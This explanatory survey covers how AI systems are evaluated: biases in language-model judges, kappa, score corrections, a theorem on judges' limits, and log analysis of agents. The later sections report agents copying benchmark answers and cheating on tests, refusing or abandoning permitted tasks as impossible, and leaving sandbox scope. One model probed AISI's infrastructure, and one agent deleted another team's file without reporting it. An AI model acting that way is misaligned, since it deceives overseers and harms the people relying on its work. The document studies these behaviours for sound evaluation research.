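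These results support the demand ratings more directly than the ability estimates, because the programs learned from the ratings and didn't use the ability profiles. The ratings don't depend on the tested models' results, which answers the objection that they are circular, but they still depend on the rater and on human ideas of what makes a task hard. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applied a different set of 18 scales, with two language models as raters. The raters didn't agree reliably on two of the scales, and the researchers merged the other 16 into eight because many of them tended to rise and fall together.

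The scales also need harder items. Few of the items were at level 5 or above, and the strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, is far behind current systems. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half the weight in the fit. If a current model solved nearly all the items, its estimated ability would depend heavily on that assumption.

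## Language models as graders and how to check them

Every method for combining test results assumes the grades are correct. For open-ended work such as legal opinions or advice to doctors, those grades often come from a language-model judge. Some of a judge's mistakes are systematic, so a larger test doesn't average them out.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

The evaluator gives the judge the task and the output to grade, usually with a rubric that lists what a good output should do. The prompt may also contain a reference answer, a few graded examples and instructions on how to format the verdict.

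*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge to grade answers to open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. One question asks what ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, does in muscle contraction. The official answer yields three criteria: the response must say that ATP provides energy, mention that the bridges between two muscle proteins detach, and name the proteins, actin and myosin. The judge reads the question, the response and the criteria, then marks each criterion as met or unmet and gives a short justification. A response that meets two of the three criteria gets 6.67 out of 10.

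Grading with these criteria takes little knowledge of biology, because they contain the answer. Without a rubric or reference answer, a judge has to determine what counts as a correct response. But if the rubric is wrong or incomplete, the judge applies the same mistake to every system.

In pointwise grading, as in the ATP example, the judge marks one output at a time. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes pairwise grading as the dominant method and cites research in which it often matched people's preferences better than pointwise grading did. Pairwise grading can't show how good the answers are, though, because both may be wrong.

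Software must then extract the verdict from the judge's reply. Most evaluators ask for a fixed format and try again if the reply doesn't follow it. Another method uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as its next token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a 75% preference for the first answer, which shows how close the decision was.

### Order, length and style

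A judge that compares two answers may favour the one shown first or the one shown second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges by showing them each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the answer shown first half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that rate, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2 points. Newer models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was still off by 8.3 points.

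The direction of position bias can change with the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite on a set of summaries. The order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict in 329 comparisons, and the model chose the second summary in 83% of them. The order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, and it chose the second summary in 87% of them, although it was only 4.1 points from neutral in Norman and colleagues' test. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, which doubles the number of comparisons to run.

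Longer answers are often more complete, so a preference for length may be partly justified. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness by padding some answers without improving them and cutting others short. All five judges could identify the more complete answer, but at least three also tended to prefer padding. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded version. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). The results may be compatible, because a correlation across ordinary answers mixes the effects of length and quality, while padding changes only the length.

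Writing style can affect marks even when the judge is told to ignore it. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers and rewrote each one in three ways, with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. They told two open models from 2024 to grade only the content. On essays, informal language lowered the mark by an average of 1.90 points out of 10 with one model and 1.20 with the other, and non-native phrasing lowered it by 1.35 and 0.90. Marks for mathematics and programming answers barely fell. Essays are harder to rewrite without weakening the argument, so some of the deductions may have been justified.

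Judges also tend to be lenient. When Sabiá-4, the judge in the Brazilian study, disagreed with people, it had usually accepted a criterion that they considered unmet. Leniency helps weak systems most, because they produce more wrong answers for the judge to accept.

### Preference for a model's own answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. Writing better answers wouldn't produce this gap, because all the judges ranked the same answer. All eight models favoured their own work, including some whose answers ranked near the bottom. Removing the judges' rubric didn't eliminate the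 effect, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 positions.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause. A judge may favor a familiar style, or it may rely on the same medical assumptions that led to the answer, in which case it will also mark the answer's mistakes as correct. Ansari and colleagues' measure also can't show which judge's ranking was closer to the truth, because it compares judges with each other and not with doctors.

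Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove the effect of style by having judges grade selections instead of written text, on a task with no objectively right answer. Self-preference disappeared when the selections were unlabelled. But judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whoever had made it. This suggests that the preference in blind tests comes from something in the text, and that evaluators should hide authorship as well.

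Some apparent self-preference may be incompetence, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also miss the error in its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how strongly a judge favours its own wrong answers with how strongly it favours wrong answers from another model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as self-preference. Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like them.

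### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

To check a judge, evaluators have people grade a sample of the same outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Raw agreement can mislead when most outputs are correct. If people accept 90 of 100 answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all 10 that they rejected.

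Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders accepted answers at their usual rates but independently. For the judge that accepts everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. A second judge that accepts 85 of the 90 correct answers and 5 of the 10 wrong ones also agrees with people 90% of the time. This judge and the people each accept 90% of the answers, so pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

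Reporting the judge's performance separately for correct and incorrect answers is more informative. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The second judge has a sensitivity of 94% but a specificity of only 50%, which neither its agreement nor its kappa shows. Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are correct, but 0.59 if nine in ten are.

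Sabiá-4 agreed with one human grader on 89.5% of criteria, for a kappa of 0.69. Two human graders agreed with each other on 94.5%, for a kappa of 0.82. That level of agreement is a more realistic target than perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that experts have compared, Norman and colleagues found that agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The two figures differ partly because the agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties.

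A judge that does well on one task may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge on the kind of output they want it to grade.

### Three recent checks of judges against people

Having a language model grade the same answers repeatedly shows whether its scores are consistent, but not whether they are accurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, grade 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated weakly with the average scores of nine human graders (0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen), although the humans agreed closely with each other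 (0.97). LLaMA's scores were too high by an average of 23 points, and Qwen's by 9.5. Both judges are small and old, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so these correlations don't show how well current judges perform.

The second check concerns German law exams, in which students write long solutions to cases. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) validated its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on 45 solutions, each with three blind reviews from a pool of five human reviewers. The judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average on a 100-point scale, but its mark for a single solution typically differed from theirs by about 11 points.

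Nagl and colleagues also tested whether a judge could replace a reviewer. The test compares the judge with each reviewer in turn to see which agrees better with the other reviewers, with some allowance in the judge's favour. A judge passes if it matches or beats at least half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five on human-written solutions but none on model-written ones. All five other judges tested also did worse on model-written solutions, possibly because fluent writing hides missing steps. The sample is too small to establish that GPT-5.4-mini passes on human-written solutions (the 95% interval for the share of reviewers it matches or beats runs from 15% to 95%). The drop on model-written solutions is still worrying because the benchmark is meant for grading models, and the researchers would have missed the drop if they had checked the judge only on human-written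 solutions.

Language model judges can grade very well when they are given a short correct answer to compare against. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare short answers with reference answers. Two people independently graded 400 of the same answers. The judge agreed with one person on 98.8% and with the other on 96.2% (kappas of 0.97 and 0.93), while the two people agreed with each other on 97.5%. Half the answers in the sample were correct and half were incorrect, so the judge could not have reached this level of agreement by giving every answer the same grade. The agreement does not show that the reference answers were right, because the people used them too.

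### Correcting a judged score

If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct its scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. The judge accepts some outputs that are correct and some that are not. If the true rate of correct outputs is θ, the rate that the judge reports is, on average:

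judged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives judged rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity). Solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which means the judge is more likely to accept a correct output than an incorrect one. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a judged score of 72% is corrected to (0.72 − 0.3)/0.6, or 70%, and a judged score of 60% is corrected to 50%. Two systems with these judged scores differ by 12 points, but their true rates differ by 20. This judge overstates true rates below 75%, because it wrongly accepts more outputs than it wrongly rejects, and understates true rates above 75%.

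The correction adds uncertainty, because evaluators have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels. Suppose the judge graded 1,000 outputs, and people labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs to measure its errors. The variance of the corrected score is:

[0.72 × 0.28/1,000 + 0.3² × 0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.7² × 0.9 × 0.1/100]/0.6²

The first term in the brackets comes from the limited number of outputs, the second from uncertainty about specificity and the third from uncertainty about sensitivity. We divide by 0.6² because the correction stretches the scale. The variance is 0.00231, so the standard error is 4.8 points and the 95% interval is ±9.4 points. The uncorrected score of 72% would have an interval of only ±2.8 points, but it would be centred on the wrong value. Grading a million outputs instead of 1,000 would narrow the corrected interval only to about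 ±8.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

With that many labels, evaluators could also do without the judge. If people graded 200 random outputs and accepted 70% of them, the interval would be ±6.4 points, narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than human grading with the same number of labels. If both are 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They found no judge accurate enough to be worth using this way on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

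### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, called prediction-powered inference, estimates the judge's average error directly. Evaluators have people label a random sample of the outputs, subtract the judge's score on that sample from the people's score, and add the difference to the judge's score on the other outputs. If people accept 70% of the sample and the judge accepts 72%, the difference is −2 points, so a judge's score of 72% on the other outputs becomes 70%.

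A refined version of the method takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain human score, choosing the weights that minimise the variance. If the judge is uninformative, its verdicts get zero weight, so in theory this version is never less precise than the human labels alone. The intervals below assume 200 human labels and 1,000 other outputs that only the judge has graded.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | What must be the same in the labelled sample and the test |
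|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72% | ±2.8 | Uses no labels and is right only if the judge's errors happen to cancel out |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 70% | ±9.4 | Sensitivity and specificity |
| People alone | 70% | ±6.4 | The true rate |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | ±6.2 | The average difference between people and the judge |
| The same, with the best weights | 70% | ±5.3 | That difference and the true rate |

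The assumptions matter when evaluators reuse old labels. Suppose the labels come from an earlier system whose true rate was 50%, and the judge's estimate was 60%. Prediction-powered inference would then subtract 10 points from the new system's 72%, giving 62%, which is 8 points too low. The correction for sensitivity and specificity would still give 70% if those two figures hadn't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer their method for this reason.

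But sensitivity and specificity can change too. If the new system's wrong answers are more convincing, the judge's specificity might fall from 0.7 to 0.5. It would then accept 78% of the outputs, and a correction based on the old figures would give an estimate of 80% correct when the true rate is 70%. A judge's preference for its own answers causes the same problem, because its error rates then depend on which system it is grading. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. It is safer to label a random sample of the outputs under test, because prediction-powered inference then needs no assumption about how the judge makes its mistakes.

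### The factor-of-two limit

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. Each output in their setting has a true score of 1 or 0, which is hard to obtain, and a score of 1 or 0 from the judge, which is easy to obtain. Let b be the system's true success rate and a the share of outputs on which the two scores match. Evaluators have both scores for n random outputs and only the judge's score for any number of others.

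The theorem applies if a is at least 0.5 and no greater than b. In that case, every unbiased estimate of b that uses only these scores has at least half the variance of a simple average of the n true scores. Since the variance of that average is inversely proportional to n, the judge can at best halve the number of true scores needed for a given precision, however many outputs it grades.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that the saving in human labels depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones. The judge's scores account for a share ρ² of the variation in the true scores, and evaluators can remove the uncertainty from that share by averaging a very large number of the judge's scores. Only human labels can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method does better, so a judge can multiply the value of each human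 label by at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

The second part shows that ρ² is at most one half. A short argument runs as follows:

1. Try to guess an output's true score from the judge's verdict. Always guessing "correct" is wrong with probability 1 − b. Following the judge is wrong with probability 1 − a, which is no better because a is no greater than b. Doing the opposite of what the judge says is wrong at least half the time, which is no better either. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 1 − b.
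2. Among the outputs that received a particular verdict, let r be the share that are truly correct. The variance of their true scores is r(1 − r), and the best guess is wrong for the smaller of r and 1 − r. Since the larger of the two is at least a half, the variance is at least half the error rate.
3. Averaged over both verdicts, the variation that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. The total variation is b(1 − b). Dividing the first by the second shows that 1 − ρ² is at least 1/(2b), and so at least one half.

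The limit is a best case. Suppose a system answers correctly 80% of the time, and a judge marks 85% of its correct answers as correct and 60% of its wrong answers as wrong, so it agrees with the true scores 80% of the time. Even unlimited verdicts from this judge would only reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 820. Dorner and colleagues tried models of the time as judges on two benchmarks, and the saving reached a factor of two only when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

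### Judges at the frontier

The theorem's condition is most likely to hold when a developer releases a system that is better than every available judge. Evaluators also most want a cheap substitute for experts when they assess such systems. A weaker judge can reverse the ranking of stronger systems. Suppose the judge answers yes-or-no questions and marks a system as right whenever their answers match. If every system correctly answers all the questions that the judge answers correctly, the systems can differ only on the questions the judge gets wrong. The best system gets the most of those questions right, so it disagrees with the judge most often and receives the lowest score.

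High agreement is not enough to prevent such errors. A judge that agrees with the true scores 95% of the time could overrate one system by 5 points and underrate another by 5. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, evaluators could trust the judge's ranking only for systems more than 10 points apart. Leading systems often differ by only a point or two, so agreement would have to be above 99% to rank them reliably.

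Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. A completed sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to fill in. A judge can therefore be more accurate than the system it grades, in which case the limit no longer applies. Dorner and colleagues extend their result to this case. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the system's mistakes, it can multiply the value of each label by up to 2/ε, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle multiply it by up to 20.

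Reference answers often make checking easier. Suppose a judge like the one Chauhan and colleagues tested has an error rate of 2.5% on correct and incorrect answers alike, and the system is right half the time. Each human label could then provide as much information as about ten would without the judge. But people have to produce the reference answers first, so much of the human work just happens earlier. Evaluators can then reuse those answers to grade every later system.

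For much professional work, checking an answer is not obviously easier than producing one. A judge that lacks the right dose of a drug can't check whether a doctor's answer contains it, and noticing a gap in a legal argument may be as hard as avoiding one. Judges can also become less accurate as the systems they grade improve. Singh and colleagues trained nine judges on answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from weaker, mostly older models. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair by the same model, regardless of their order. All nine were less accurate on answers from stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training the judges on the stronger models' answers instead improved their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The stronger models date from 2024 and early 2025, but evaluators still have the same reason to recheck a judge with each new generation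 of systems.

The theorem also assumes that the human labels are correct. When experts disagree, or the system is more accurate than they are, even many labels may not establish its success rate. These limits don't rule out using judges to grade weaker systems, find outputs that an expert should review, or search logs too long for people to read.

### What to report about a judge

Readers can't assess a judged score if they know only that "an LLM" gave it. In September 2026, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, proposed a set of 45 questions for people who use language models as judges. The questions are grouped into five cards:

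- The context card covers the task, the outputs to be graded, who will use the results and what risks they face. A summary that informs medical decisions needs stricter checks than a summary of book reviews.
- The criteria card asks what counts as good, where the criteria came from, how the evaluators validated them and what they leave out.
- The prototyping card covers a small pilot study with both random and difficult cases. Evaluators list the models and prompts that they tried, describe their tests of validity and reliability, and explain when they stopped making changes.
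- The pipeline card records the judge's exact version and settings, the date of access, the full prompt, the type of grading, the cost and the way in which software turned replies into scores.
- The evaluation card asks how the evaluators checked the final scores, whether they reported results for separate groups, and what harm a wrong result could cause.

The cards are partly meant to discourage people from relying on someone else's validation. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that people often treat a judge as valid because it did well in earlier research on a different task. The pilot study is a chance to find such problems before running the full evaluation. The researchers suggest starting by deciding what the judge must never do, which is often easier than defining perfect grading.

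Santos and colleagues already disclose much of what the cards request. Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria from the official answers, graded the responses and was one of the 21 models tested. They chose it partly because its developer provided free credits. They checked 200 verdicts against human judgments, on 11 of the 880 questions in the full evaluation. With these details, readers can see that Sabiá-4's own ranking deserves more caution than those of the other models.

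The cards leave evaluators to decide how much agreement is enough, since that depends on the task. They don't specifically call for sensitivity and specificity. If evaluators report both, along with the number of human labels and which systems produced the labelled outputs, readers can correct the score themselves and see how wide the interval should be.

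## What logs show that scores do not

Even a perfect grader records only whether an agent succeeded, so evaluators have to read the logs to learn how it succeeded or failed. Two agents that pass a bug-repair task get the same mark, although one may have traced the fault through the code while the other copied the maintainers' repair. A failing mark also doesn't distinguish an agent that made a small syntax error from one that deleted a whole branch of the project.

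*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. Execution covers its reasoning, tool calls and their results. Outputs are the final answer and its grading, ideally with the grader's rubric and decision. The benchmark, the scaffold and the provider may each add instructions, so evaluators can have trouble working out exactly what the agent saw. Without the full instructions, they can't judge whether a shortcut broke the rules.

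### Scores that are too high or too low

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from prominent benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from METR, AISI and other evaluators. Some agents had scored too high because they avoided the work that the tests were meant to measure. In tests of web research, agents found the benchmark's dataset online, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for AI systems, and copied the answers. One agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code, but it read accompanying text files instead.

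Other scores were too low because of tool errors or faulty grading. In many evaluations, tool errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. Researchers at Transluce, which makes software for reading logs, improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing packages missing from the default scaffold. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and so underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

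Refusals also count as failures in a score. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, an early study, tested agents based on nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several gave up easily on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said in effect that the task was impossible with the information provided. A refusal is a failure for a customer who needs the work done, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

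### Half the tasks in an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues examined the τ-Bench Airline benchmark in detail. It has 50 tasks in which an agent serves an airline customer played by a language model. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and measured pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five tries.

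The researchers first looked for tasks that agents completed less than 5% of the time and that stronger agents failed relatively more often, since a faulty answer key can produce that pattern. They used these tasks to write a rubric. Under the rubric, a failure was the benchmark's fault if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably carried out the customer's request, and a flaw in the task or its answer key best explained the result. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to the logs, and the researchers then checked each task by hand.

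They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, so the simulated customer could ask for something the answer key did not cover. The other eight had errors in the database, tools or grading, such as a date of birth that differed between the answer key and the database.

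Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original average is equivalent to 10.4 of the 50 tasks, and the new one to 10 of the remaining 25. The removed tasks had therefore added almost nothing to the score, which supports the conclusion that agents could rarely pass them, at least as graded. The increase doesn't show that agents would pass 40% of the removed tasks if they were repaired. Removing them may also have made the benchmark easier, if they involved more complicated requests than the others. The rubric applied only to failed runs, so it could not detect undeserved passes. A fairer estimate would require repairing the 25 removed tasks and running the agents again.

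Kirgis and colleagues finished their analysis before learning that researchers at Amazon had already reviewed the same benchmark. The Amazon team found 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had found. The two reviews agreed on 82% of the tasks (kappa = 0.64). It is therefore fairly certain that about half the tasks are faulty, but less certain which ones.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find the runs in which an agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. This difference would matter to an airline, because real customers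 would soon learn which arguments work. Kirgis and colleagues expect some of the models to "degrade catastrophically" with such customers. Thirteen scripted tasks can't establish that, but the result is a good reason to test separately whether customers can persuade an agent to break policy.

### From reading logs to counting behaviour

A few striking logs don't show how common a behaviour is. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe how to get from reading logs to counting what happens in them. They use Inspect Scout, open-source software from AISI and Meridian Labs, to run scanners, which are programs or language models that search logs for a given pattern. As an example, they investigate why scores were unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which agents look for a hidden string called a flag.

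1. They set the purpose of the analysis, which was to find out whether they could trust the evaluation.
2. They put the logs in a database and removed empty and incomplete runs, leaving 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. They read a sample. Some agents had declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these cases but missed refusals in other words.
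4. They narrowed the question to whether refusals were affecting the results, and listed the signs of a refusal, both direct (such as "I'm not able to") and indirect (such as working on something else).
5. They wrote a scanner, in this case a prompt that asks a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or complete refusal. The scanner reads the whole transcript, because agents sometimes refuse and later comply. In early trials, the scanner's model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers made the prompt clearer.
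6. They validated the scanner against human labels. It chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 samples.
7. They used the results to count refusals by model. Evaluators could also rerun the affected tasks or test whether refusals predict failure.

The 99.0% is probably a little optimistic. One researcher on the project supplied all the labels, which Dubois and colleagues justify by saying that refusals are fairly objective. After looking at the validation results, the team widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task by calling it unsolvable, then tested the new scanner on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the final version on logs that weren't used to refine it. For more subjective judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters who haven't seen the scanner's verdicts.

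People need to label some logs that the scanner did not flag, to estimate how many cases it missed. Suppose a scanner searches 1,000 logs for cheating and flags 50, and people confirm 45 of them. This shows that 90% of its flags were correct, but not how many cases it missed. If people then read a random 100 of the other 950 logs and find four more cases, the best estimate is that the scanner missed 38. It would have caught only 45 of about 83 cases, or 54%. Even if people found no cases in those 100 logs, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 28 missed cases.

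How much a log scanner's errors matter depends on what it is used for. If a company wants to know whether its agent ever deletes a database, the scanner should flag anything suspicious, because people can quickly dismiss false alarms. To estimate how often agents cheat, evaluators need the rates of false alarms and missed cases to be low, or at least known. To find out whether cheating has raised a score, they should also count the cases in passed and failed runs separately, because cheating in a failed run doesn't raise the score.

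### How often agents cheat

In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language-model tool to search the logs of its past tests for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks with patches that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, which raised its score by one percentage point. On Cybench, CAISI found four runs in which an agent had solved the challenge by using a published solution, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and no guess was right.

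AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested tried to cheat in at least some cybersecurity runs. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its scanner may miss cases. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

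Counts from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define cheating differently. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit that found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs, but its own figures also include failed attempts and suspicious searches.

Some evaluators now build tests to measure how often agents cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from one such test for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes it as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes Gray Swan's results for a model called Beam, agents can complete the tasks honestly or by doing something the instructions forbid. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures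 below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
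| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but small gaps mean little. With five runs in each of 25 scenarios, a single cheating run gives a rate of 0.8%.

The averages also depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. In a hacking exercise, Beam stayed within the permitted scope in all five runs when it could solve the task that way, but left it in four out of five when that was the only way to finish. A test with more tasks that can't be finished within scope would have given Beam a higher rate. The five runs without a violation are also weak evidence that Beam stays in scope when it can, since they are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 45%.

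*CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, gives higher rates of cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Both figures can be right because the tests offer different opportunities to cheat. According to the CheatBench paper, a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities the benchmark's designers had planted.

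### Would better benchmarks make logs unnecessary?

Many of the problems that people find in logs are faults in the benchmark, which evaluators should fix. The developers of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, closed several loopholes that agents had used, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes. But evaluators often learn about such loopholes by reading logs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks become longer and agents more capable. In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible, and the model did something nobody had planned to test. It went beyond the test environment and tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

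People mostly use benchmark scores to predict how an agent will do on other tasks, so it matters how the agent succeeded. An agent that repairs a bug by finding the published fix gives its user a working program, but it could not repair a new bug that way. Kirgis and colleagues therefore ask whether a success would survive a small change in the scaffold or environment. For some claims, though, only the outcome matters, and a valid proof of an open problem is a success however the model found it. An agent can also complete its assigned task but cause harm elsewhere. In one of Gray Swan's runs, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

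The most serious objection is that most scanners for complex behaviour are themselves language-model judges, so they reintroduce the errors that evaluators hoped to avoid. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a particular behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the task. They also consider scanning logs cheaper than the alternatives, because the judge reads each log only a few times, while an agent has to process a growing record at every step.

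Their own results only partly support this reply. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers judged faulty, but also 12 of the 25 sound ones. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 35 of the 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the faulty tasks and nine of the sound ones. Both models had high sensitivity to faults but low specificity, which makes them useful for deciding what people should read but unsuitable for making the final decision.

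Some behaviours can be detected without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds forbidden files to existing tasks and uses ordinary software to record every time an agent reads or changes one. The record leaves little doubt about whether the agent touched the files, but an agent that cheats in another way is counted as honest.

Detecting an attempt to exploit the grading software doesn't show that the attempt affected the score. *BenchShield* (2026) reports that some agents try to exploit a weakness the software doesn't have, and that the usual records almost never establish that an attempt affected the score. Evaluators therefore need records of what the grading software did as well as what the agent did.

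### When a log is too long to read

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analyse a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to carry out a machine-learning research project and write a paper about it. The agent handed work to other agents 79 times, and together they produced about 13 million tokens. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take a person about 80 eight-hour days, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

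Transect, the paper's software, arranges such a run on a timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as when the main agent started another agent or received a message from its human operator. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing. Each label links to the passage it describes, so reviewers can check it without reading the whole log.

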